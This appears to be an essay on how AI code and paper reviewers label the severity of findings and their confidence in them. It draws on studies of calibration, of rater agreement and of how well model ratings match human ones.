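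This also makes the acceptance figures hard to interpret. A low acceptance rate may mean that doctors are too tired to notice real dangers, or that the system puts trivial ones in its top grade. Zhang and colleagues' test for useful code review comments has the same ambiguity.

### Probabilities and trust after false alarms

The stricter alarm in the chemical plant did well partly because a missed fault was no worse than a needless repair. When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as with the hospital script, even well-judged warnings will often turn out to be false. A warning of "a 30% chance" might then protect the reader's trust better than a flat objection, because it doesn't look like a mistake if there turns out to be no problem.

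LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested the cry-wolf effect with 354 participants in a game about icy roads. On each trial, participants saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a decision aid, then chose whether to salt a town's roads or risk ice. LeClerc and Joslyn varied how many false alarms participants had experienced and found a moderate effect. According to a press release about the study, PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), people are more likely to trust and follow a warning if it includes a probability.

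*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* describes a similar game in which players decide whether to pay for protection against a possible loss. Forecasts with probabilities persuaded more players to protect themselves than firm recommendations did, because false certainty made the recommendations more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Combining a probability with a recommendation kept most of the benefits of both. A follow-up found little evidence that players would do as well with an explanation of how the risk figures led to the recommendation, but without the figures.

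A reviewer that posts only findings above its threshold is in effect giving firm recommendations. The follow-up suggests that explaining the threshold to the reader would not replace a probability on each finding. In both games, though, people made the same kind of decision repeatedly with simple payoffs, and the forecaster had a probability worth stating. A poorly calibrated reviewer could lose trust faster by giving numbers, since the reader can eventually see that the numbers are wrong.

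### What carries over to a written review

The students in the chemical plant had only a colour and a few words to go on. A written finding can point to a line of code and explain what is wrong with it, so the reader can check. Two of the same researchers had already studied a simple form of checking with 60 participants, half of whom could click to see a picture of the container's contents. Fifteen green marks meant that it was sound and sixteen that it was faulty, so checking gave a definite answer.

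Participants who could check the alerts checked 92% of them when the alarm was yes-or-no. With a three-stage alarm, they checked 92% of the yellow alerts but only 37% of the red ones, and responded to the other red alerts with an immediate repair. The two groups made equally few wrong decisions, far fewer than people who could not check, and the group with the graded alarm completed more of the chemical orders. Once people could check, they stopped ignoring the weak alerts, and the grades saved them time without making them miss more faults.

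This is the most encouraging result for a reviewer that labels its findings, but counting marks takes seconds, while looking up a study protocol takes longer and may not settle the question. The drug alerts show that giving a reason isn't enough. They named the interacting drugs, and the doctors knew their patients, yet the doctors in Boston dismissed about nine in ten of the alerts. A review tool that posts 20 comments just before a merge, with a button to dismiss them all, would recreate much of the same problem.

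Participants' sharp distinction between red and yellow also depended on practice. They had seen dozens of alerts with immediate feedback, and faults were common. A researcher who receives six findings on a paper may never learn how often "medium confidence" proves right, so the label will probably guide them less well. The hospital tiers also graded how much harm an interaction could do, rather than how likely that harm was in a particular patient. A doctor can believe that an interaction is serious and still have a good reason to override the alert.

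The students could not tell which six of the 34 yellow containers were faulty, so they could only repair all of them, none of them, or a random few. An author who knows the work may immediately recognise some of the real flaws among 34 findings, but not if they skip them because they are labelled low-confidence.

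## Severity labels in code review

Like the drug-alert tiers, a severity label in code review should grade only the harm a flaw would cause, not how likely the flaw is to be real.

### Harm if the flaw is real

Suppose the reviewer of the hospital script has two findings. It sees a 30% chance that the script uses the wrong date, in which case fixing it now would save the analyst 120 minutes. It also sees a 90% chance that a filter is faulty, in which case fixing it now would save 40 minutes. The expected saving is 36 minutes for each, so a reviewer that includes its doubts in the label might call both "medium". But if the analyst remembers that the protocol asks for diagnosis dates, the date error becomes certain, and the expected saving from fixing it rises to 120 minutes. The "medium" label is then wrong because it includes a doubt the analyst no longer has, while a label based on harm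 alone would still be right.

A severity label should reflect how likely users are to encounter a bug, because that affects how much damage the bug does, but not how likely the reviewer is to be right that the bug exists. A real bug may crash a program for every user or only for the few with an unusual setup. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), a model rates a defect's impact, reach and detectability separately, and a rule computes the label from the three ratings. For example, a defect is critical if it can lose data in a default or mainstream setup. *CR-Bench* (2026), a test set for code reviewers, likewise defines severity as the extent of a bug's impact on the system and records its root cause separately.

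### What the tools' labels mean

Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a service in which Claude reviews pull requests, lists three labels. "Important" marks a bug that the author should fix before merging, "Nit" marks a minor issue, and "Pre-existing" marks a bug that the pull request did not introduce. Before posting, the service checks possible findings against the code's behaviour and drops the ones that seem false. It therefore handles doubt mostly by filtering, so the label can describe importance instead.

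"Pre-existing" describes where a bug came from, not how bad it is. An old bug that leaks patient records gets the same label as an old bug that misaligns a heading. The service never blocks a merge itself, but it publishes the number of findings under each label, and a team can use those counts to block merges with any Important findings. Neither old bug would trigger that block. This may be fair to the author, who caused neither bug, but someone still needs to be told about the leak.

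The default line between Important and Nit suits production code, but a team can redefine it in a file of review instructions. Anthropic's sample file reserves Important for problems that would break behaviour, leak data or prevent a rollback, and it caps the number of nits. Another suggested rule tells the reviewer to report problems in a folder of scripts only if they are "near-certain and severe", which treats probability and harm as separate conditions.

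Even with clear definitions, the right label can depend on code elsewhere in the program. The documentation's example of a nit is a function for reading expiry times that silently returns zero when its input is malformed. A user has to log in again if the program treats zero as "already expired", but the same bug is a security hole if the program treats zero as "never expires".

Codex's priority levels also depend on what the team wants. If a team has Codex treat typos in documentation as P1 so that it will post them, typos share a label with much worse problems. P1 then means "worth posting" for that team, and readers have to look at the finding itself to learn how serious it is.

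CodeRabbit puts headers such as "Potential issue", "Refactor suggestion" and "Nitpick" on its comments. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, used these headers to study how CodeRabbit reviews code written by AI agents. They found a fourth header, "Verification", on 9,525 comments, and declined to treat the four as an ordered scale of severity. This seems right, since a request to verify an assumption may concern a crash or a typo, and "potential" expresses doubt rather than harm. Refactor suggestions were more common on pull requests by Claude Code (35.0%) than on those by GitHub's Copilot (10.5%). An ordered scale would make this look like a difference in how serious the two agents' mistakes were, when the agents may have been doing different kinds of work.

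### How well people agree

The best evidence on whether people agree about severity comes from computer security. In the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a rater answers eight questions about a security flaw, such as whether an attack requires the victim to do anything. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10 and a rating from None to Critical. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, stresses that the score measures severity, not risk.

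Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work. One of the flaws lets an attacker store a harmful script on a web page, where it runs when somebody opens the page. Asked whether the attack requires the victim to do anything, 58% said yes, and a statistical measure showed almost no agreement. (The official examples suggest that opening the page counts.)

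Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 24 went down and 27 went up. The participants had not become stricter or more lenient as a group, so most of the changes look like noise.

Wunder and colleagues chose flaws and questions that experts expected people to disagree about, so agreement on ordinary flaws is probably higher. But the participants were professionals with a formula and official guidance, which is more than most code reviewers have. Years of experience with CVSS did not affect how correct their answers were. Consulting the guidance helped, but about 30% had never read it. One participant admitted to picking an arbitrary answer to force a low score. A formula makes ratings consistent only if people agree on its inputs, and the same limit applies to a rule that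 computes severity from impact, reach and detectability.

### Models' labels against human ones

Anthropic has published the largest recent comparisons, from its use of Claude Mythos Preview to search for security flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that expert contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases, and to within one level in 98%. The contractors agreed with the model much more often than Wunder and colleagues' participants agreed with themselves. One possible reason is that the contractors were validating reports that already carried a rating, and it is easier to accept a rating than to arrive at the same one independently.

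Severity labels were less accurate in a larger sample. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers 1,752 findings in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. Assessors, mostly from six independent security firms, confirmed the rating for 1,094 (62%), judged 493 real but less severe than claimed, and judged 165 invalid. The model therefore overstated the severity of real flaws about three times as often as it reported flaws that did not exist.

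The software's maintainers disagreed with the model even more. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, analysed Anthropic's public record of disclosed flaws for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers often know whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, which the model may not. They may also be reluctant to call their own software dangerous.

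In all of these comparisons, people mainly checked findings that the model had rated as severe. Any noisy rater's highest ratings will include some that are too high by chance, so part of the drop would occur even if the model did not overrate flaws on average. The comparisons also provide little evidence about severe flaws that the model rated too low. Mythos Preview rated 16,817 of its 23,019 findings medium or low. Anthropic does not report how many of those an expert would have rated higher, which is the number that matters to a reader who skips everything below "high".

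A model can also give the same flaw different severity ratings on different runs. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025), GPT-4o rated usability flaws twice on a scale from 0 (no issue) to 4 (catastrophe). For most websites, the two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of around 0.6 or higher, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o was less consistent about how severe a flaw was than about whether there was one.

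Wrong severity labels can distort reviewers' scores. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a score that gives critical findings a weight of 4, high 2, medium 1 and low 0.5. Suppose a pull request has one critical flaw and four medium ones, and a reviewer finds only the critical one. Its weighted recall is 4/8, or 50%. If the answer key wrongly lists the critical flaw as medium, the same review's recall falls to 1/5, or 20%.

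Models often assign the severity labels used to score AI code reviewers. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to label the defects in *CR-Bench-v2*, and they warn that its errors carry through to the results. When allowed to critique and revise their work, reviewers built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini found 46% and 49% of the high-severity defects, but only 27% and 26% of the medium-severity ones. Two smaller models showed no clear difference. The gap may mean that good reviewers mostly miss milder flaws, which would be reassuring, but Claude may also have been more likely to label conspicuous defects as severe.

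Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, found a weaker pattern using six severity levels, with human checks on the model's annotations. On average, seven models found 41% of trivial defects and 52% of both major and critical ones. In the individual cases the researchers examined, severe defects usually left clearer signs in the code and the discussion. The exception was "Blocker", the level for defects that stop other work, where the models found only 42%. Blockers were rare, so this may be chance, but Blocker is also the only level defined by what the team can do next.

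### When a new model shifts the grades

Flores and Vijay (2026) describe a vendor's test of Claude Opus 4.8, which CodeRabbit ran on 100 open-source pull requests. The baseline was the mix of models CodeRabbit was already selling. With the new model, critical findings fell from 35 to 29 and major findings from 119 to 81, while minor findings and nitpicks each roughly doubled.

Flores and Vijay's working explanation is that Opus 4.8 follows instructions literally, so a prompt such as "only report high-severity issues" makes it hold back more than earlier models did. They recommend letting it report broadly and filtering the findings afterwards. Literal obedience might explain the missing critical findings, but not why minor ones doubled, since a model that obeyed such a prompt would drop those first. Perhaps the model found many of the same flaws and graded them lower. That would fit with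 its raising what a senior reviewer would have flagged on 61% of pull requests, compared with 62% for the baseline. However, Flores and Vijay do not match the findings one by one, so their test can't show whether this happened.

Either way, a team that shows its developers only critical and major findings would have seen 29% fewer of them after the switch, without changing any settings. Anyone who filters by severity therefore needs to recheck the filter whenever the model changes.

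### Defects that reviewers named and accepted

A flaw can be missed even though the reviewer found it, if the reviewer grades it too low. The most direct evidence comes from *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), in which Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 reviewed the same 90 patches. AI agents had written the patches to resolve reported issues in the web framework Django. All 90 passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard based mainly on stronger tests. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers.

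The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests, but they could not see the stronger tests or the official fix. They were told to reject a patch only if it missed a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered, and to put other remarks in the feedback. The verdict therefore worked like a severity label with two levels.

| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Accepted, but feedback named the defect | Correct patches rejected (of 35) |
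|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 | 11 | 2 |
| Opus, medium | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Opus, high | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 | 9 | 3 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 | 12 | 3 |
| Haiku, low | 43 | 12 | 2 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 | 13 | 7 |
| Haiku, high | 28 | 16 | 4 |

All three models accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low, although the difference for Sonnet narrowly missed significance. For Opus, medium effort worked almost as well as high and cost 20% less. Haiku at high effort cost less than a cent per review and accepted only two more wrong patches than Opus at medium. But even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

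In many of these acceptances, the reviewer had noticed the defect. Of the 290 reviews in which reviewers accepted a wrong patch, they named the defect in 111 and part of it in another 64. They raised no concern in only 106. Of the 205 reviews in which they rejected a wrong patch, they named the defect in 146. Across both groups, reviewers named the defect in 257 reviews and accepted the patch anyway in 43% of them.

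Reviewers named the defect in 69 of 165 reviews at low effort and 103 of 165 at high effort. The number of reviews that named the defect but still accepted the patch also rose, from 35 to 42. These totals suggest that a large part of the gain from higher effort came from finding more defects, or at least writing more of them down. Shen and colleagues suggest that effort may work partly by changing the reviewer's decision about whether a defect matters.

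The false objections were also mostly disputes about which defects justify rejecting a patch. In 18 of the 27 rejections of correct patches, the reviewer described a real defect that the official fix shares, and in another five it described a real defect outside the scope of the issue. The reviewer described a nonexistent defect only once.

The reviewers may have been right to accept some of the "wrong" patches, because the stronger tests derive from the official fix, which can do more than the issue asked for. Claude Opus 5.5 judged after the experiment that the issue required the tested behaviour for only six of the 55 wrong patches. It judged that the behaviour was not required for 32 and that the requirement was unclear for 14. The other three failed no test. Reviewers accepted the patch in 31% of reviews where the issue required the behaviour and in 65% where it did not. Without the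 32 patches, no model shows a significant advantage for high effort over low. Shen and colleagues did not determine how many of the 111 acceptances were mistakes rather than reasonable readings of the issue, and no person checked the models' coding.

Some of the 111 defects, then, were probably not graded too low. But as with the analyst's choice of visit dates, the files often don't show whether an issue requires a certain behaviour. A reviewer that lists a defect under minor remarks because it suspects the behaviour isn't required has mixed probability into its severity label. It could instead say that the defect is serious if the behaviour is required, and separately state its doubt or ask the author.

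How much this matters depends on who or what acts on the review. A developer who reads the feedback on an accepted patch can still catch the defect, but an automatic gate that checks only the verdict will merge the patch, even though the log contains an accurate description of the defect. A gate that counts only Important findings will also merge a patch with a serious bug marked as a nit.

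## Confidence labels in code review

A confidence label shows how likely a reviewer thinks it is that a finding is correct, which a severity label does not. It can be a number, such as 80%, or a word, such as "likely". For generated code, *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) suggests that a trustworthy number would let developers decide how much checking to do, from using the code as it is to having several people go through every token. A reader could treat review findings the same way, provided that findings labelled 80% are correct about 80% of the time.

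### Measuring calibration

If a reviewer's confidence labels are well calibrated, about 80% of the findings labelled 80% will prove real. Checking this takes many findings, because a single finding is either real or not. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), the most common measure of calibration in deep learning is expected calibration error (ECE). Computing it involves sorting the findings into bins by stated confidence and taking the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share that proved real. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of findings in each bin. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the finding is real and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better on both measures.

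Suppose a reviewer reports ten findings and labels five of them with a confidence of 0.8 and five with 0.2. Three of the first five turn out to be real, and one of the second five. Another reviewer reports the same ten findings but labels each one 0.4, the share that is real overall.

| Number of findings | Real? | Graded label | Squared error (each) | Flat label | Squared error (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
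| 3 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 2 | No | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The graded labels are 0.2 too high in the upper bin, where 60% of findings are real, and exactly right in the lower bin, so their ECE is 0.1. Their squared errors add up to 2.2, which gives a Brier score of 0.22. The flat labels have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24.

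The flat reviewer has a perfect ECE, but its labels don't help the reader decide where to start. A reader with time for five checks will find three real flaws by following the graded labels and an average of two by following the flat ones. If each flaw is worth 40 minutes, the earlier figures give a threshold of 0.5, and the flat labels lead the reader to ignore all ten findings. The graded reviewer's Brier score is only slightly better, because that score combines calibration with the ability to separate real findings from false ones. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) warns that a low calibration error doesn't establish that a confidence score is safe for high-stakes use.

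### Asking the model

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask for one. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write 36,000 programs for 100 security-critical Python tasks. After each program, they asked the model for the probability that the program was secure. This measures the model's confidence in code it has just written, which may differ from its confidence in a finding about someone else's code.

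All three models were overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.25 for Gemini and 0.41 for Qwen. Insecure programs that the model had rated at least 0.8 likely to be secure made up 33.9% of GPT-4o-mini's output, 17.5% of Gemini's and 38.3% of Qwen's. Siddiq and colleagues infer that about a third of GPT-4o-mini's highly rated programs were insecure, but 33.9% is a share of all its programs, including those with low ratings. Only about 14% of its programs were secure, so even if all of those had high ratings, about 70% of its highly rated programs would still have been insecure. In a second test, the models patched security flaws in real repositories, and between 70% and 83% of the patches were both highly rated and insecure.

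Part of this overconfidence comes from how the researchers scored the answers. They told the model to assume that the program passed its functional tests, but then counted any program that failed those tests as insecure. When they left out the failing programs, the ECE fell to between 0.15 and 0.29. In the repositories, a patch that did not build also counted as insecure. The paper also gives much lower shares of highly rated insecure programs, from 9% to 17%, for what appear to be the same Python tasks, and does not explain the difference. The models are overconfident on any of these figures, but it is hard to say by how much.

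Direct measurements on reviews are rarer. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review 228 hardware modules written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Half of the modules were buggy. Each model gave a verdict, its confidence and a short reason, without running the code. The table shows five of the models, with average confidence calculated by adding the accuracy and calibration gap that Mahmud reports.

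| Reviewer | Verdicts that were right | Average confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97% | 90% | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 100% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 98% | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79% | 100% | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 99% | 0.33 |

Four of the five models reported almost full confidence on average, although their accuracy ranged from 66% to 97%. Gemma 4 stated full confidence on 224 of the 228 modules, so its labels barely varied and overstated its accuracy. Mahmud concludes that models that reason at length are well calibrated, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's good score mostly reflects how seldom it was wrong. The score gives little indication of whether Gemini can tell which of its verdicts are wrong.

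The order of the answer also matters, because a reviewer that states its confidence before investigating can only guess. When Mahmud asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict and confidence, GPT-4.1's Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.13 and Gemma 4's from 0.21 to 0.09. Asking GPT-4.1 for the same reasoning after the verdict made its score slightly worse. Much of the gain came from better verdicts (GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%), but the change is easy to make.

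*Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 96 backtests, which are trials of a trading strategy on past data. Half contained a planted flaw, and the other half were sound versions of the same backtests. In 281 audits, the models stated a confidence above 0.85, with an average of 0.94. When these high-confidence audits covered sound backtests, the models wrongly flagged a flaw 35% of the time.

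Another result from Ulesov and colleagues is more encouraging than they suggest. They gave the same model different roles. As an "auditor", it made no mistakes about which backtests were flawed, and its average confidence was 0.95. As a "risk manager", it flagged six of the 48 sound backtests and missed two flawed ones. It was right in 92% of its audits, very close to its average confidence of 0.91. A reviewer that makes more mistakes should be less confident, although Ulesov and colleagues say that confidence moved in the wrong direction. However, average confidence can match accuracy even when the individual labels are uninformative. In *VibeCheck* (2026), where models evaluated AI-written unit tests, higher confidence went with slightly better tests, but quality varied widely among tests with the same confidence.

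### Reading token probabilities

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each. Averaging these probabilities gives a confidence score without prompting the model to state one. Siddiq and colleagues found that this did far worse than prompting, with an ECE of about 0.80, because the models assigned high probabilities to the tokens in programs that turned out to be insecure. Training on human feedback may also make these probabilities less reliable, according to the survey on foundation models. In code review, a model can also describe the same bug in many ways, so the probability of one wording is not the probability that the bug exists.

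In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that averaging token probabilities hides the few tokens that matter. A bug fix may copy 50 lines unchanged and alter one comparison, and the fix is wrong if that comparison is wrong. They therefore tried using the lowest probability the model gave any token as the measure of confidence. They tested 14 open models on fixing bugs, fixing security flaws and revising code in response to review comments. Like Siddiq and colleagues, they measured confidence in the code a model produces, even in the third task, where a person wrote the review comment.

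They converted each raw score into a probability with a curve fitted to earlier cases. With ordinary averages, this often gave nearly the same confidence to every fix, like the flat reviewer in the table above. On security fixes that had to pass a static analysis tool, this happened to 11 of the 14 models with averages, but to only two with the lowest token probability. When CodeLlama-70B fixed ordinary bugs, the averages gave no fix more than a 0.44 probability of exactly matching the human one, so a team that required 70% confidence would have received no fixes. The lowest token probability, with a more elaborate conversion, supported thresholds up to 0.73.

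### Repeating the review

A developer can also run the reviewer several times and count how often it reaches the same result. This works with any model but multiplies the cost. Siddiq and colleagues tried a version that took 20 programs for the same task and used the share that passed the tests as the confidence. The ECE was close to zero, but only because the confidence was calculated from the test results it was supposed to predict. The method also gave all 20 programs the same confidence.

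Mahmud ran three models five times on each module. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the same verdict all five times on 215 modules and was wrong about two of them. Its majority verdict was wrong on seven of the other 13, so disagreement between runs flagged seven of its nine errors. GPT-5.4 was unanimous on 212 modules and wrong about 28 of them, so disagreement flagged only ten of its 38 errors. Repeated runs can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time, and GPT-5.4 made many more of those.

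A second model can help with such errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash's repeated verdicts were unanimous on 214 modules and wrong about nine of them. When a single Flash verdict matched a single Haiku verdict, the shared verdict was wrong for only one of 209 modules. Adding a second model did not help Haiku to a similar degree. When Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed, they were wrong about two of 219 modules, which is no better than when Haiku's own repeated verdicts were unanimous.

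Agreement is harder to interpret when the reviewer searches freely for bugs. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller et al., 2026) had coding agents audit 20 repositories as they stood at the start of 2025, then compared the findings with the bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. On average, only 57% of the findings from one GPT-5.6 Luna run appeared in another. Recurrence weakly predicted whether a finding would match a bug that maintainers fixed. About 7% of a typical run's findings matched one, compared with 10.5% of those that appeared in all ten runs.

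A panel of other models, which had to try to demonstrate each bug, confirmed 84% of the findings that matched no fix, so the low percentages don't mean that most of the findings were wrong. Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers would fix only 21–27% of the agents' findings within ten years. A label of 85% would therefore be about right if it meant that the bug exists, but far too high if it meant that somebody will ever fix it. A team has to decide which of these the label should predict before it can measure calibration. Whether a bug gets fixed is a harsh test, since maintainers may not know about the bug or may not have time to fix it.

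Another option is to have a separate model score each finding, as the panel did. An early example, *ReviewRanker* (2023), gave confidence scores to code review comments. Comments with high scores were generally easy to understand and suggested clear changes, while those with very low scores were often too short to follow. Such scores may have been a reasonable guide to comments people wrote in a hurry, but they are a poor guide to comments by a language model, which can write a clear and specific comment about a bug that does not exist. A scorer that tries to reproduce the bug, as Paina and colleagues' panel did, is less likely to score such a comment highly.

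### Recalibrating on past comments

If a reviewer's labels are consistently too high, a team can correct them using its own records. It collects past comments with their stated confidence, notes which ones developers accepted, and replaces each label with the acceptance rate for that label. In the example with ten findings, 0.8 becomes 0.6 and 0.2 stays the same. This reduces the ECE to zero and the Brier score from 0.22 to 0.20. With many different labels and few comments for each, it is safer to fit a smooth curve. The usual choice is Platt scaling, which Lin and colleagues used:

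log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *ws* + *b*

Here *s* is the raw score, *p* is the corrected probability, and the past cases determine *w* and *b*. As long as *w* is positive, the findings stay in the same order, so recalibration cannot make a reviewer better at ranking them. If the raw scores are almost unrelated to the outcomes, *w* is close to zero and every finding gets roughly the average probability, which is why Lin and colleagues got flat labels.

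Acceptance records, like Zhang and colleagues' test of usefulness, count a correct comment as wrong if the developer ignored it. The records can also count a wrong comment as right, because complying is sometimes quicker than arguing. They cover only the comments the tool posted. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, points out that a review pipeline that drops some findings can compute its error rate only on those it kept. If a tool posts no comments labelled below 0.7, its records can't show whether a label of 0.5 is too low. To find out, a team would need to have someone check a sample of the unposted findings as well.

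A correction can also stop working when the model changes. In Mahmud's test, Gemma 4 was overconfident by 21 points and Claude Haiku 5.5 was underconfident by 7. If a team subtracted 21 points from Gemma's labels and kept doing so after switching to Haiku, the corrected labels would average about 69% confidence for verdicts that were right 97% of the time.

New repositories cause similar trouble. Lin and colleagues fitted their curves on between 1,600 and 1,950 earlier cases per task. For bug fixes, where fixed rules defined what counted as a bug, one curve was enough, and the ECE was at most 0.08 when the lowest token probability was used as the confidence score. For revisions in response to review comments, where reviewers can ask for almost anything, it was usually 0.14 or more. Fitting separate curves to clusters of similar cases reduced CodeLlama-70B's ECE from 0.21 to 0.10 when a revision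 had to match the human one exactly. But finding good settings for the clusters required 20–40% of the new test cases, or roughly 180 to 360 comments with known outcomes, which a small project may take a long time to collect. Formal guarantees may not carry over either. Kwon cites a study by Kotte in which the error rate exceeded its target in 14 of 16 transfers to a different dataset.

The right confidence for an objection depends on how common bugs are, even when the model and the kind of code stay the same. GPT-5.4 flagged 110 of Mahmud's 114 buggy modules and 33 of the 114 correct ones, so 77% of its objections were right. If only one module in ten were buggy and GPT-5.4 still flagged the same share of each kind, only 27% would be right. A team that knows both base rates can make this correction without collecting new outcomes. When the odds of a module being buggy fall from 1:1 to 1:9,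 the odds that an objection is right also fall by a factor of nine, from 3.3 to 0.37.

Telling the reviewer about the base rate in advance may also help. Ulesov and colleagues added a warning to their prompt that sound backtests were common. When DeepSeek V4 Flash read the backtests' code, it flagged ten of the 48 sound ones without the warning and none with it, and it still caught all 48 flawed ones. But GPT-4o mini flagged 38 of the sound ones even with the warning, so a team can't assume that a prompt that works for one model will work for another.

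### A failing input instead of a number

A reviewer that can run code may not need to estimate whether a bug exists, because it can show the reader an input that triggers the bug. In Shen and colleagues' test of Claude reviewers on Django patches, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch included a reproduction, meaning either an input with its output or a command with its result. The reader can rerun the reproduction without knowing how well calibrated the reviewer is.

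This also makes less certain findings worth raising. If a failing input cuts the check from ten minutes to two, the threshold for a flaw worth 40 minutes drops from 0.5 to 0.37. Reproducing the failure makes the finding much more likely to be real. A written explanation is less reliable. Mahmud found that Llama 3.3 flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the bug in only 41% of them. A developer who followed an incorrect explanation might have dismissed a correct warning or changed code that was not broken.

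A reproduction shows how the code behaves, but not whether that behaviour is wrong. Only 16 rejections in total lacked a reproduction, so at least 11 of the 27 rejections of correct patches had one. The assistant with the hospital script could run it with both dates and report how many patients enter or leave the group. The analyst would then know how much the choice of date changes the group, but not which date is right.

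Some real bugs are also hard to reproduce. In Paina and colleagues' data, 10.8% of the bugs that maintainers fixed appeared only in a specific environment, compared with 4.7% of the bugs that agents found. Another 3.8% of the maintainer-fixed bugs needed someone to look at the output, compared with 0.7% of the agent-found bugs. A team that accepted only findings with a failing input would get fewer false objections, but would push the reviewer further towards the bugs it already finds most easily. When the reviewer can't reproduce a bug, it could say what it tried and why that failed, and give a confidence label.

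## Severity and confidence in the review of scientific papers

A failing input can show a programmer that a bug exists, but few criticisms of a scientific paper have such conclusive evidence. An AI reviewer can recompute a percentage, notice that a number in the text differs from the one in a table, and check some proofs by machine. *KAPPA* (2026) describes agents that check proofs in statistics papers using Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Re-checking one corrected lemma took 17 minutes and cost $5.06. But no program can establish that a psychology experiment measured what it claims to measure, or that a study needed another control group.

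### Errors, changed conclusions and matters of taste

Harm is also harder to grade in a paper, because it depends on what the paper claims. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) looked for mistakes in published AI papers. One robotics paper gives the number of optimization steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. This error may confuse anyone who tries to repeat the work, but it doesn't change the conclusions. A paper on optimal control relied on a ratio of probabilities that does not exist for the policies it studied, which invalidated three of its four main theoretical results. Other criticisms don't involve an error. A reviewer may want a comparison with another method or find the work unoriginal, and experts can disagree about either without having misread the paper.

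These distinctions matter because almost every paper contains an error of some kind, so telling a reader only that a paper contains an error may well be true but useless. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports a test in which three open models were asked whether articles in eight journals contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost all of them, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for over 90% of the articles in six of the journals. Many of those answers were probably wrong, but Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 papers, and people confirmed most of the flags they examined.

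### From SPOT to the systems of 2026

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, May 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers with 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision. The precision figure counts every objection outside the list of known errors as false. *FLAWS* (2025), another benchmark, warns that withdrawn preprints may contain errors besides the one that led to the withdrawal. Still, when experts examined the models' objections to a few withdrawn papers, they found only one real error missing from the list, a wrong unit.

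The false objections to those papers would have taken very different amounts of time to dismiss. In a materials science paper, o3 reported a contradiction between an optimal acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 M and the 0.2 M used in the experiments. The chemists who did the work would know at once that 0.2 M was the concentration before mixing. In a mathematics paper, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro objected only to Section 3, the one part that the real gap did not affect. Rejecting those objections required an expert in the field.

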